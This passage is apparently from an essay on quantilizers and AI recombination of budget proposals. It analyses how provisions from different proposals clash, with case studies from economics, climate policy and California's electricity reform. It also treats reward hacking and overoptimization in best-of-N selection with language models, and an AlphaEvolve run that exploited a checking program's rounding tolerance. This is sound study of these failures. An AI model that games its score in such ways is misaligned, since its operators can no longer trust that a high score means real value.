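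These factors leave out some advantages of going slowly. If the new pension starts to drain the treasury in its third year, the government can repeal it before adopting anything else. Authors can also write each year's proposals for the law as it then stands, so somebody will at least have considered how a new provision fits with the old ones. That should make the lottery itself safer than a random mixture of ten old budgets. Going slowly helps less with harm that appears only after the last provision is in place, or with a change that the government can't undo.

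## How provisions from different proposals interact

An author who writes a whole budget can check each of its 20 provisions against the other 19. When an AI mixes ten budgets, most provisions end up beside ones that their authors never saw. The care that went into the original budgets limits the average harm from mixtures only if hidden harm is roughly additive across provisions. Whether it is depends on the real policies and can't be settled by a theorem.

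### Pairs that nobody has checked

In the running example, even rare clashes could affect most mixtures. A random mixture has 190 pairs of provisions, and an average of 171 join provisions from different authors, so no author has checked them. Suppose authors remove every clash from their own budgets, and each unchecked pair has a 1% chance of a clash that the score leaves out. Then only 18% of mixtures are free of such clashes, the same share as for legal clashes at that rate. The AI can exclude a package that is legally impossible, but it can't exclude one whose clash it doesn't see.

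| Chance that an unchecked pair clashes | Clashing pairs in the whole pool | Mixtures with at least one clash | Highest chance of a clash with *q* at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 2 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 17 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 86 | 58% | 100% |
| 1% | 171 | 82% | 100% |
| 2% | 342 | 97% | 100% |

The ten original budgets contain no clashes at any of these rates. Once the rate passes about 0.4%, more than half of all mixtures contain a clash, and a quantilizer that keeps the best half could choose a mixture with a clash every time.

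Most clashes might be minor. If each clash has a hidden cost of 1 and the clash rate is 1%, the average mixture has a hidden cost of 1.71, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 has an expected hidden cost of at most 3.42. If only one clash in a hundred is ruinous, the first row of the table applies, and 1.7% of mixtures are ruinous.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that authors check their own work. Suppose instead that 1% of all pairs clash before any checking, and that authors catch only some of the clashes in their own budgets.

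| Share of their own clashes that authors catch | Whole proposals with a clash | Mixtures with a clash |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 82% |
| 90% | 17% | 82% |
| Half | 61% | 84% |
| None | 85% | 85% |

When an AI mixes parts of different budgets, it loses the checking that each author did on their budget as a whole. This does hardly any extra damage if the authors were careless, but it does more damage the more carefully they checked.

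The model also distributes clashes at random. At a rate of 1%, the pool contains 171 clashing pairs. A single provision can be combined with 171 provisions by other authors, nine on each of the other 19 matters, so one provision could account for every clash in the pool. Such a provision might let any citizen veto any payment, in a budget whose author planned everything else around that rule. Clashes would then occur only in the 10% of packages that include this provision, instead of in 82% of packages.

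Shared text also makes clashes less likely. If all ten authors copy the existing law on half of the matters, each has already checked their own new provisions against that text. A mixture then has only about 40 unchecked pairs of provisions, and a third of the mixtures contain a clash.

The model includes only harmful interactions between pairs of provisions. Real provisions can also clash in larger groups or make each other work better.

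### Two improvements that do harm together

Economists have long studied such clashes. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1973, a reprint of their 1956 paper), Lipsey and Lancaster considered an economy that can reach its best possible state only by meeting several conditions, such as competition in every market and a price on all pollution. They showed that if something prevents the economy from meeting one condition, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy.

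In a small example, stone from a quarry sells at a price that starts at 12 and falls by 1 for each unit sold. Each unit costs 2 to dig, and its dust does 3 worth of damage to the neighbours. The net value of *Q* units to society is therefore 7*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is highest at 7 units. Competing companies ignore the dust and dig until the price falls to their cost of 2, which happens at 10 units.

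Author 2 would tax each unit at 3, equal to the damage from the dust. Author 5 would give one company the sole right to dig, because a monopolist keeps the price up by selling less. With these numbers, it sells half as much as competing companies would.

| Provisions in force | Units dug | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 20.0 |
| Author 2's tax | 7 | 24.5 |
| Author 5's monopoly | 5 | 22.5 |
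| Both | 3.5 | 18.4 |

Either provision is an improvement by itself, but adopting both leaves society worse off than adopting neither. The tax adds 4.5 when companies compete and subtracts about 4.1 when there is a monopoly, so it has no fixed value. An AI that scored each provision by its effect on the existing law would rate both highly and combine them.

The theory of second best also applies outside economics. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarizes a general version by Wiens (2020), in which a society has a list of features and every combination of features has a value. If that value is a sum with a separate term for each feature, the best choice for one feature doesn't depend on the others, and the problem the theory describes doesn't arise. The theory therefore applies only when the additive assumption that protects the quantilizer's guarantee fails. It shows that harmful combinations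 are possible, but not how common they are.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, however, argued that when policymakers can reach neither the ideal nor the second best, applying the ideal rule wherever they can is the best policy under quite general conditions. For mixtures, this would mean taking the best provision on each matter without considering the others. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this argument and restated the original lesson that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

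The quarry example suggests that Ng's advice makes some sense for people who know nothing about the context. If competition and monopoly are equally likely, the average gain from the tax is slightly under 0.2. But an AI that assembles a budget has the text of every provision, so it has no good reason to treat the context as unknown.

### Climate policies that work better in combination

Evidence from climate policy suggests that provisions often work better together. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They first searched each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport for large drops that comparison countries did not share, then looked for policies introduced within about two years of each drop.

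They found 69 drops, averaging 19%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched drops coincided with two or more policies. In the buildings sector, emissions fell by about 32% on average when a ban or phase-out of fossil-fuel heating was part of a mix, but by about 13% when it was the only policy. Labels and cuts to fossil-fuel subsidies appeared only in mixes. Taxation was the exception, doing about as well alone as in a mix, or better.

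The study also shows how easily observers can credit one provision with the combined effect of several. Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013, and emissions from electricity dropped sharply in 2015 and 2016. Earlier research had attributed most of the drop to the carbon price, but Stechemesser and colleagues point out that the price was one of many policies, including stricter air pollution standards, support for renewable energy and the announcement that coal plants would close. A country that adopted only the carbon price might cut emissions much less than it expected.

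Much of this apparent evidence of interaction could arise without any. A mix contains more policies, so it should cut emissions more even if each policy works independently. Three separate measures that each cut emissions by 13% would together cut them by 34%, slightly more than the average for mixes that included a ban. The method also detects only drops above a minimum size, which ranges from 4.5% to 13%, so two measures that each cut emissions by 4% might be detected only when combined. To demonstrate an interaction, researchers would have to compare a mix's effect with the combined effect of its parts, which requires estimates for each part alone.

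Stechemesser and colleagues call the comparison suggestive and acknowledge that one policy might account for most of a mix's effect or that another might weaken it. They also started from cases where emissions had fallen, so their results do not show how many mixes failed.

The electricity sector in developing economies offers weak evidence that context matters. Pricing measures made up about 13% of the measures adopted there, but none coincided with a large drop in emissions. One explanation is that a carbon price does little where the electricity market isn't competitive, which would be an interaction of the kind Lipsey and Lancaster described. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), which presents the same research, attributes the result partly to prices being too low, which is a simpler explanation. This group also had very few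 large drops overall.

Provisions that strengthen each other can improve a package, but they can also mislead an AI that mixes proposals. Suppose the AI learns from past mixes to expect a 32% reduction from a ban on fossil-fuel heating. It then takes the ban from one proposal and leaves out the tax and subsidies that accompanied it. If the ban alone achieves 13%, the AI's score is 19 percentage points too high. The lost benefit has the same effect as a hidden cost, even though no provisions in the package conflict.

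### Mismatched economic institutions

Hall and Gingerich (2009) test for interaction more directly in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*. They examine a theory that rich economies come in two types. In a liberal market economy such as the United States, companies can hire and fire workers easily and depend on shareholders who can sell at any time. In a coordinated market economy such as Germany, companies have long-term investors, while unions and employers' associations negotiate wages and protect jobs.

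According to the theory, each arrangement works because its parts fit together. A company whose investors will tolerate a bad year can promise its workers secure jobs and then invest in production methods that depend on loyal, specially trained staff. A company whose shareholders demand profits every quarter needs to be able to cut its workforce quickly. A company with impatient shareholders and a workforce it can't reduce would do worse than either.

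Hall and Gingerich scored 20 countries on two scales from 0 to 1. One measured how far companies coordinated labour relations by negotiation instead of by markets, and the other did the same for corporate governance, which covers the relations between companies and their investors. They then estimated how the two scores, and the product of the two, related to annual growth in income per person from 1971 to 1997. If the two institutions had separate effects that simply add up, the product would have no effect. In all four versions of their model, the product had a large positive effect. One version predicts these growth rates:

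| | Corporate governance by markets | Corporate governance by negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour relations by markets | 2.99% | 0.61% |
| Labour relations by negotiation | 1.21% | 2.83% |

Both matched combinations do well and both mismatched ones do badly. Over 20 years, growth of 2.99% a year makes people about 80% richer, while growth of 0.61% makes them about 13% richer.

Suppose half of the proposals in a pool use the American arrangement for both matters and half use the German one. A random whole proposal is always matched, with average predicted growth of 2.91% a year. If the AI draws the two provisions independently, half of the packages are mismatched, and the average falls to 1.91%. The two averages would be equal if the provisions' effects were additive, so the drop of one percentage point is due to the interaction.

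That effect is large, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. Each country's scores stay fixed throughout the period, so the 538 yearly observations describe only 20 different combinations of institutions. Fixed scores also ruled out the standard method of comparing each country with itself over time, which would have controlled for other lasting differences between countries. Because the two scores tend to go together, few countries are likely to be near the mismatched corners of the table, where the model makes its worst predictions.

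Most of Hall and Gingerich's estimates remain significant when they leave out doubtful cases, and they called their findings remarkably robust to these omissions. But in the most demanding version of the model, which adds political variables and allows for unmeasured differences between countries, the interaction was significant only at the 10% level even with every case included. It was no longer significant at that level when they left out Denmark alone, Italy alone, or both countries along with the early years for New Zealand and Britain.

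The wider theory also has critics, including Mark Zachary Taylor, who published evidence in 2004 against its account of technological innovation. A later test, *The Effect of Varieties of Capitalism on the Relationship of Institutional Gearing*, uses data from 31 countries and reports that the fit between institutions mattered more for growth in liberal and coordinated economies than in a third, "hierarchical" type. But it covers only 2011 to 2015, a short time to observe the effects of institutions that last for decades.

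The direction of the result is still more believable than the exact numbers, because the mechanism makes sense and the interaction was positive in every version of the model. The harm also need not be hidden, since an AI whose score predicts growth for whole packages could learn to avoid mismatched institutions, although an AI that adds up separate scores for each provision could not.

### California's electricity reform

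A conflict between provisions of California's electricity reform took about two years to become obvious. In the early 1990s, large private utilities generated most of the state's electricity and delivered it at regulated prices, which were well above the national average. Reformers wanted generators to compete. The utilities had expensive nuclear plants and old contracts whose costs they might never recover in a competitive market, and they wanted customers to cover these "stranded costs".

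In May 1995, California's utilities commission published two designs. The majority of commissioners preferred a single pool, run by the grid's manager, through which generators would sell their power. The alternative relied on direct contracts between generators and customers. According to the California Senate Office of Research's *History of AB1890*, the utility Southern California Edison favoured a pool, while its rival PG&E and the large industrial users wanted a different system. Governor Pete Wilson brokered a deal that included a pool, direct contracts for large users and compensation for stranded costs.

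James Sweeney, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes this mixture as more complex and less coordinated than either original design. The mixture also gave the pool and the grid to separate organizations, although other countries normally kept these functions together. The commission adopted this separation in December 1995.

The provision that caused the worst trouble was a later change by the legislature. The commission had planned to add a charge to electricity bills to pay for the stranded costs, and to reduce that charge whenever it would push prices above their January 1996 level. Under this plan, if generators raised their prices, the utilities could still pass the increase on to customers. In 1996, the legislature turned this limit on one charge into a limit on the whole retail price. It cut small customers' rates by 10% immediately, then froze them until the utilities had recovered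 their stranded costs, or until March 2002 at the latest.

The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0 (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History*, 1996). The rate cut and the freeze helped win those votes, according to a newspaper account that the Senate researchers cite.

The reform was a compromise, and its market design itself combined parts of rival plans. *Something for Everyone*, a 1996 article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, noted that the law largely kept the commission's broad outline. The office of Steve Peace, the senator who led the negotiations on the bill, later said that this structure was already settled and that the governor would have vetoed any change to it. The legislature then added a freeze to a market it had not designed, so the free wholesale price and the frozen retail price came from different authors, much like an unchecked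 pair in a mixed budget.

The freeze was supposed to help the utilities. While wholesale electricity was cheap, they could use the difference between the frozen price and the wholesale price to pay for their old plants. Suppose 5 cents of the frozen price per kilowatt-hour covered the electricity itself. At a wholesale price of 3 cents, a utility had 2 cents left over, but at 15 cents it lost 10 cents, and its customers had no reason to use less. The law made no provision for a wholesale price above the frozen price.

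The new market opened in the spring of 1998, and more than a year later the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that the transition had been flawless and the system reliable. Anyone who judged the reform on its first two years would have rated it well. Then wholesale prices soared. Electricity cost Californians $10.9 billion more in the summer of 2000 than in the summer before, according to a newspaper estimate quoted by the California Senate Office of Research, and the losses brought utilities to the edge of bankruptcy.

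*The History of Electricity Restructuring in California* blames the crisis not only on the two provisions but also on tight supplies across the West, rising gas prices, the complicated market design and the generators' market power. There were also safeguards. The utilities could have bought contracts that protected them against high wholesale prices, but they thought these were overpriced and turned them down. The commission could have ended the freeze by reducing the stranded costs it allowed the utilities to recover. Sweeney suggests that few participants foresaw that it would fail to do this when necessary.

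California therefore fits the pairs model only loosely, because the full disaster required several conditions at once, some of them outside the law. Still, a reader who compared the two price rules could have asked what would happen if the wholesale price rose above the retail price. Hundreds of people took part in years of public hearings, yet the final law did not provide for that case. This weakens the assumption that people who examine a package as a whole will find its clashes. It also makes the case weaker evidence against mixing by machine, since human authors and legislators produced this package without AI.

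### What clash rate to assume

These three cases support the view that interactions between provisions are common enough to matter and can help or hurt. They don't provide the percentage required for the pairs model. California is a well-known failure, so it can't show how many compromises work. The climate study used cases selected for their success, and Hall and Gingerich examined only one pair of institutions. No one appears to have measured how often the provisions of budgets or constitutions clash.

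How often provisions interact probably varies a lot by subject. Spending on libraries has little to do with spending on lighthouses, except that both draw on the same money. Rules about courts, auditors and ministers exist partly to restrain one another, so removing one is likely to change the effect of the others. A constitution consists mostly of rules like these, so its provisions probably interact more often than those of an ordinary spending bill.

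In a random mixture, helpful interactions don't cancel out the harmful ones. Authors combine provisions they expect to work together, so a whole proposal should contain more helpful pairs than chance would. In a random mixture, only a tenth of the pairs have both provisions from the same author. Mixing can also create helpful pairs that no author thought of, such as one author's ban with another's carbon tax, and an AI with a good scoring method could search for these. The gain then depends on how well the score predicts the effects of untried combinations.

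Operators could try to estimate the rate of clashes in their own pool by having experts examine a random sample of the 17,100 new pairs. As with random packages, if the experts checked 299 pairs and found no clashes, operators could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. But a rate just below 1% would still leave a clash in about four out of five mixtures. Each clashing pair appears in 1% of all mixtures, so the pool can contain only one such pair if the share of affected mixtures is to stay at about 1%. To be 95% confident that there is at most one, the experts would have to check about 13,300 pairs and find no clashes.

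## When choosing among recombinations amounts to optimizing

Experts are unlikely to find every clash by reading, but the operators can limit how strongly the AI selects. Picking the best of the ten original budgets takes 3.3 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and picking the best of all 10<sup>20</sup> packages takes 66.4. A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth (*q* = 0.1) uses 3.3 bits in either case, because *q* determines how strongly it selects and the number of packages only sets the maximum.

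### An optimizer that can only name a number

One objection to quantilizers is that they are nothing new. On this view, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to answers of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits, give or take a small constant. Safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and were not satisfied with it, so, according to the objection, quantilizers fail too.

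To test the claim on budgets, we can imagine a clerk who draws packages at random from the recombined base and numbers them. The AI may read the list but can reply only with a package's number. To match a quantilizer that keeps the best tenth, the list must include at least one package from that tenth. A list of 10 packages does so 65% of the time, and a list of 44 does so 99% of the time. Naming one of 44 packages takes 5.5 bits, 2.1 more than the quantilizer's 3.3 bits. For smaller values of *q* the difference stays at about 2.2 bits, so this half of the claim is sound.

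The other half is that a quantilizer does as well as any optimizer whose answer has a short description. This requires options with short descriptions to be common in the base distribution. They are common in the whole-proposal base, where naming an author takes 3.3 bits and each author's budget has a probability of 1 in 10. In the recombined base, "Author 3's entire budget" is just as short a description, but the package it describes has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Suppose that budget is far better than any mixture because its parts fit together. An optimizer that may name an author can pick it with 3.3 bits, while a quantilizer that draws from the recombined base would need a *q* near 10<sup>-20</sup> to pick it reliably.

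The claim also concerns only the score. A short answer is a safeguard only if somebody other than the AI decides what each answer means. When the clerk draws *N* packages at random, the AI's choice amounts to best-of-*N* sampling, which has the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. If the AI may write the list itself, it can search all 10<sup>20</sup> packages, put its choice at number 1, and select it with a one-digit reply. So the objection is roughly right about performance, but it leaves out the base distribution, which provides the protection.

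### What mixing adds to the score

Suppose every provision's score is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and a package's score is the sum of its 20 provisions' scores. A random proposal's score then has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47 points. The best of ten proposals scores, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best mixture takes the highest-scoring provision on every matter. Each of these scores 1.54 points on average, so the mixture averages 30.8 points, or 6.88 standard deviations above the mean.

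The table compares the average scores at different levels of selection. The figures for mixtures use a normal approximation, except in the last row.

| Options kept | Bits of selection | Whole proposals | Mixtures | Maximum multiple of hidden cost for mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Best fifth | 2.3 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Best tenth | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.66 | 10 |
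| Best hundredth | 6.6 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Best thousandth | 10.0 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Best millionth | 19.9 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 1,000,000 |
| Single best | 66.4 | 1.54 | 6.88 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

With *q* at 0.1, mixing raises the average score by only 8%, although it multiplies the number of options by 10<sup>19</sup>. The large gains are at the bottom of the table, where the guarantee is worthless. An AI that picks the single best mixture is optimizing, even though people wrote every provision it uses.

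Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit that explains why the number of options matters so little. In their model, the value of each option is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the selector must stay within a KL divergence of *K* nats from a base that ignores value. For any positive number *t*, a standard inequality gives

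gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* is √(2*K*)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2*K*), however many options exist. The paper does not discuss quantilizers, but their divergence is at most ln(1/*q*), so the same limit applies to them. With *q* at 0.1, the average score can rise by at most about 2.1 standard deviations. Doubling that limit requires four times the divergence, so *q* must fall to 0.0001, which allows a thousand times as much possible harm.

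Whether mixing is worthwhile depends on the average hidden cost. Suppose it is 0.01 standard deviations for both whole proposals and mixtures. Always taking the best whole proposal then guarantees an expected net value of 1.54 − 0.1 = 1.44, while the best guarantee for mixtures is about 1.8, with *q* near 0.03. But if clashes make the average hidden cost of mixtures ten times as high, their best guarantee falls to about 0.8, with *q* near 0.2, and the operators would be better off with the original budgets.

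The example also favors mixing by assuming that authors are equally competent overall. Suppose a tenth of the variation in provision scores comes from the author's general ability, so that an author who writes a good tax rule is more likely to write a good pension rule. The best whole proposal then scores 11.7 points above the average, but the best tenth of mixtures still average only 7.4, because a random mixture dilutes the best author's work with everyone else's. Mixing at the same *q* would therefore lower the score, though the single best mixture would still score much higher, at about 30.8 points.

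### When a high score stops meaning high value

These figures describe the score, and a package can score high because it is good or because the AI overestimated it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. How much of the gain is real depends on the kind of errors the AI makes.

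The mildest case is a score equal to the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the share of the gain that is real as

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The best tenth of mixtures are worth 0.83 standard deviations more than average instead of 1.66, and the single best mixture 3.44 instead of 6.88. Stricter selection still brings better packages, but the operators will be disappointed unless they halve the expected gain in advance.

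Rare, large errors are much more dangerous. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI scores every package correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by 100. The overrated packages are, on average, no better or worse than the rest.

| Options kept | Overrated packages among them | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | 0.1% | 1.75 |
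| Best hundredth | 1% | 2.64 |
| Best thousandth | 10% | 3.06 |
| Best ten-thousandth | 100% | 0 |

Operators who gradually tightened the selection would see good results until the last step, which would wipe out the whole gain. The pool of ten whole proposals would contain an overrated one only about 0.1% of the time, but the full set of mixtures contains 10<sup>16</sup> overrated ones, so an AI that maximizes the score always picks one.

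In this example all the errors are the same size, so selecting more strictly would start to pick out the better packages among the overrated ones, and true value would recover. With heavy-tailed errors it may never recover, because there are always rarer packages with larger errors. Kwa and colleagues proved this for an agent that draws at random from all options above a score threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen options falls back to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error has a very light tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

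Budget scores probably contain both kinds of error. If the AI makes modest, independent mistakes about single provisions, the sum of 20 such mistakes is close to normal, so part of the gain is real. Mistakes about how provisions interact do not average out this way. If the AI badly overrates packages that contain four particular provisions, the error affects one random mixture in 10,000, as in the table.

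A very large mistake about a single provision is worse for mild selection. Suppose the AI overrates Author 7's pension by 100 points. A tenth of all mixtures contain that pension, and these score highest, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 draws only from them. It uses all 3.3 bits on the mistake and chooses the other 19 provisions at random. But a mistake about one provision is the easiest kind to find, since reviewers have only 200 provisions to check.

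Light tails aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and the AI scores all other options correctly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from overrated mediocre options, because a large error is much more common than an equally large true value. Stricter selection can't raise the average true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because mediocre options with a true value near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.) An AI might make such errors if it judged famous successes and disasters well but ordinary budgets badly.

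*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four versions of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning when people use it as a target. The *regressional* version is the disappointment from ordinary noise. In the *extremal* version, strong selection reaches unusual options for which the score no longer tracks value. In the *causal* version, raising the score does not raise the value because the two were merely correlated. Carrying an umbrella, for example, does not make it rain. In the *adversarial* version, another agent manipulates the score.

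They present quantilization as a response to the extremal version, but they are only partly satisfied with it. Their main practical worry is that results seem to improve as the operators adjust *q*, until a failure that may be sudden. The table of overrated packages shows this pattern. They also note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers too, which matters if the AI helps to design its own replacement.

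The amount of human feedback also limits real gains. Aouad and colleagues consider a selector that learns about values only from *M* comparisons, in each of which a person, or a model in their place, picks the better of two options. If all options are eligible, the selector's real gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*M*)), however strongly it selects. This limit is about 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

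To test the predicted growth, they trained small scoring models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. However, the limit assumes that the options' values are independent, so comparing two options gives no information about a third. Budget mixtures share provisions, so experts who judged one pension would learn something about every package that includes it. The limit is more relevant to interactions between provisions, because judging one pair may give little information about another.

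### Evidence from choosing the best of many answers

Most evidence on the effects of stricter selection comes from best-of-*N* sampling with language models. Best-of-*N* raises the score less than a quantilizer with the same cap. The best of ten random mixtures scores 1.46 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.66 for a random draw from the best tenth. Best-of-*N* also stays closer to the base distribution, with a KL divergence of ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 1.4 nats for ten answers, compared with 2.3 for the quantilizer.

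Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive, so a scoring model with 6 billion parameters defined the true value. They trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, then used those imitations to select answers. As selection became stricter, true value rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted the curve

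gain in true value = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the scoring model. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models and more training data gave better results. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, true value would never have fallen.

According to this curve, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Picking the single best of 10<sup>20</sup> equally likely packages takes 46 nats (66.4 bits). If budgets followed the same curve, the top-scoring package would therefore be worse than a random one unless true value kept rising until about 11.5 nats, which corresponds to best-of-270,000. This is a long extrapolation, since even picking the best of 60,000 answers is only 15.9 bits of selection, so the experiment provides no direct evidence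 about selection this strong.

Experiments with newer models show the same decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-*N* sampling on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. To calculate it, they trained a second network to predict the scoring model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts badly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted its prediction error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

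| Problems | Score alone, best *N* | Score alone, *N* = 512 | Score with penalty, *N* = 512 | Penalty alone, *N* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was hardly ever correct. On two of the three sets, the operators would have done better to ignore the score and choose the most typical answer. The penalty worked surprisingly well on unfamiliar problems, given that the network had learned only from GSM8K. Budgets would be harder, because nearly all mixtures are unusual. A strong penalty would push the AI back towards the original proposals, while a weak one would let it choose mixtures whose parts clash.

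The quality of the scoring model matters at least as much as the amount of selection. Huang and colleagues selected from 8,192 answers per problem on GSM8K. Compared with unselected answers, selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest of four scoring models and raised it by 13.1% with the largest. They also proved that the loss from scoring errors can grow with the square root of *N*. Similarly, if a quantilizer's operators know the score's root-mean-square error under the base distribution, they can calculate that the expected overestimate is at most √(1/*q*) times that error. This factor is about 3 when *q* is 0.1, but 10 billion for the single best mixture.

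Their remedy uses a separate setting to control the strength of selection, so generating more answers makes the calculation more accurate without making the selection stricter. Like a quantilizer, it never returns an answer that scores below a cutoff, but above the cutoff an answer's probability increases with its score. In the same tests, it improved accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest scoring model and by 12.4% with the strongest. The method therefore prevented the loss from a bad score and gave up little when the score was good. This supports the idea that a large set of mixtures need not be dangerous if something else limits the selection.

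Choosing the right limit is harder. Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which true value begins to fall the *hacking threshold*, and provide an algorithm to find it. In one test, they reversed the relation between score and true value for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. A softer form of selection, tuned with their algorithm, then yielded about 10% more true value than best-of-*N* once *N* reached about 50. For scoring models that always conflicted with true value, the best choice was not to select.

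They also state a theorem that true value has at most one turning point as *N* increases, which would make the threshold easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true value, and it is false in that generality. Suppose the only good answers are those that score between the 40th and 60th percentiles and those in the top 1%. Best-of-*N* then returns a good answer 21% of the time when *N* is 1, 22% when *N* is 2, 9% when *N* is 8 and 63% when *N* is 100. The theorem does hold for best-of-*N* if true value has at most one turning point as the score increases. Operators can't count on that for budgets, where different errors may affect different ranges of the score. The tuning algorithm also needs a sample of true values, and a government would have to wait decades to learn what its budgets were worth.

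### Mixing the winners again

The AI could also recombine the mixtures it selects. Suppose it keeps the best tenth, makes new mixtures by drawing each provision at random from the packages it kept, and repeats the process. In the example with normally distributed scores, the average after three rounds is more than 4 standard deviations above the original average. A single selection would need a *q* well below 1 in 10,000 to match that. Each round makes the better provisions more common and then restores most of the variety, so the gains nearly add up. Keeping *q* at 0.1 in every round therefore does not keep the effective *q* of the whole process at 0.1, or even at 0.001. To keep the guarantee, the operators would have to compare the final distribution with the original base.

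Evolutionary search on computers works similarly and shows how productive repeated selection can be. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, stores computer programs with their scores. It prompts a language model to improve some of the better ones, then tests the results automatically. One of its programs multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Nobody had proposed this procedure before, and mathematicians can check that it is correct.

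The same kind of search also finds mistakes in the scoring program. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tried AlphaEvolve with colleagues on dozens of problems in 2025, described one where the goal was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The checking program allowed for small rounding errors in the distances. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the program could not distinguish their distances and gave a useless result a high score.

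Budgets are safer in one respect: an AI that only recombines provisions is limited to 200 existing texts, so it has fewer ways to exploit the score than AlphaEvolve's language model, which can write new code. However, one of those texts might let the finance ministry redefine unemployment, and if the score relies on official statistics, repeated selection will tend to keep that provision. Such a flaw is more dangerous in a budget because a government may not discover it until the debts come due, whereas Tao's group could look at the polygon, see the trick and correct the checking program the same day.

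## Institutions and AI systems that already take packages apart

The calculations so far keep the ten budgets fixed and change only the rule for choosing among them. Real authors would know whether the AI may take their budgets apart, and would write different budgets if it could. Arbitrators, governors and voters have been able to take packages apart for decades, and some of the people who write proposals for them have changed what they propose.

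### Two final offers or a million awards

When a union and an employer can't agree, they may let an arbitrator decide. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can write any settlement, and both sides expect a compromise, so each has a reason to exaggerate its demands. In 1966, Carl Stevens proposed *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits one last offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two without changing it. An extreme offer is likely to lose, which should push the sides closer together. Major League Baseball adopted the method for salary disputes in the 1970s, and several American states use it for police officers and firefighters, who have no right to strike.

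Most disputes involve several issues, such as wages, leave and sick pay. Under the *package* rule, the arbitrator takes one side's whole offer, so there are two possible awards. Under the *issue-by-issue* rule, the arbitrator picks one side's offer on each issue, perhaps the union's on wages and the employer's on leave, so *n* issues give 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible awards, or 1,048,576 for 20 issues.

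People disagree about which rule produces more reasonable offers. Stevens warned that the package rule could force an arbitrator to choose between two extreme and unworkable positions. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Model Clause for a New Kind of Final Offer Arbitration* (2019) acknowledges that the issue-by-issue rule lets arbitrators build a better overall solution by choosing the more reasonable offer on each claim. But the article predicts that under this rule the parties will make extreme offers on their strong claims and abandon their weak ones, and warns of "Frankenstein like awards".

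Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, defends the package rule with a model that builds on work by Brams and Merrill. Suppose a union and an employer disagree only about a wage payment. Neither knows what figure the arbitrator will consider fair, but both believe this figure is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to the fair figure. If the two offers are equally far from the mean, each side wins half the time.

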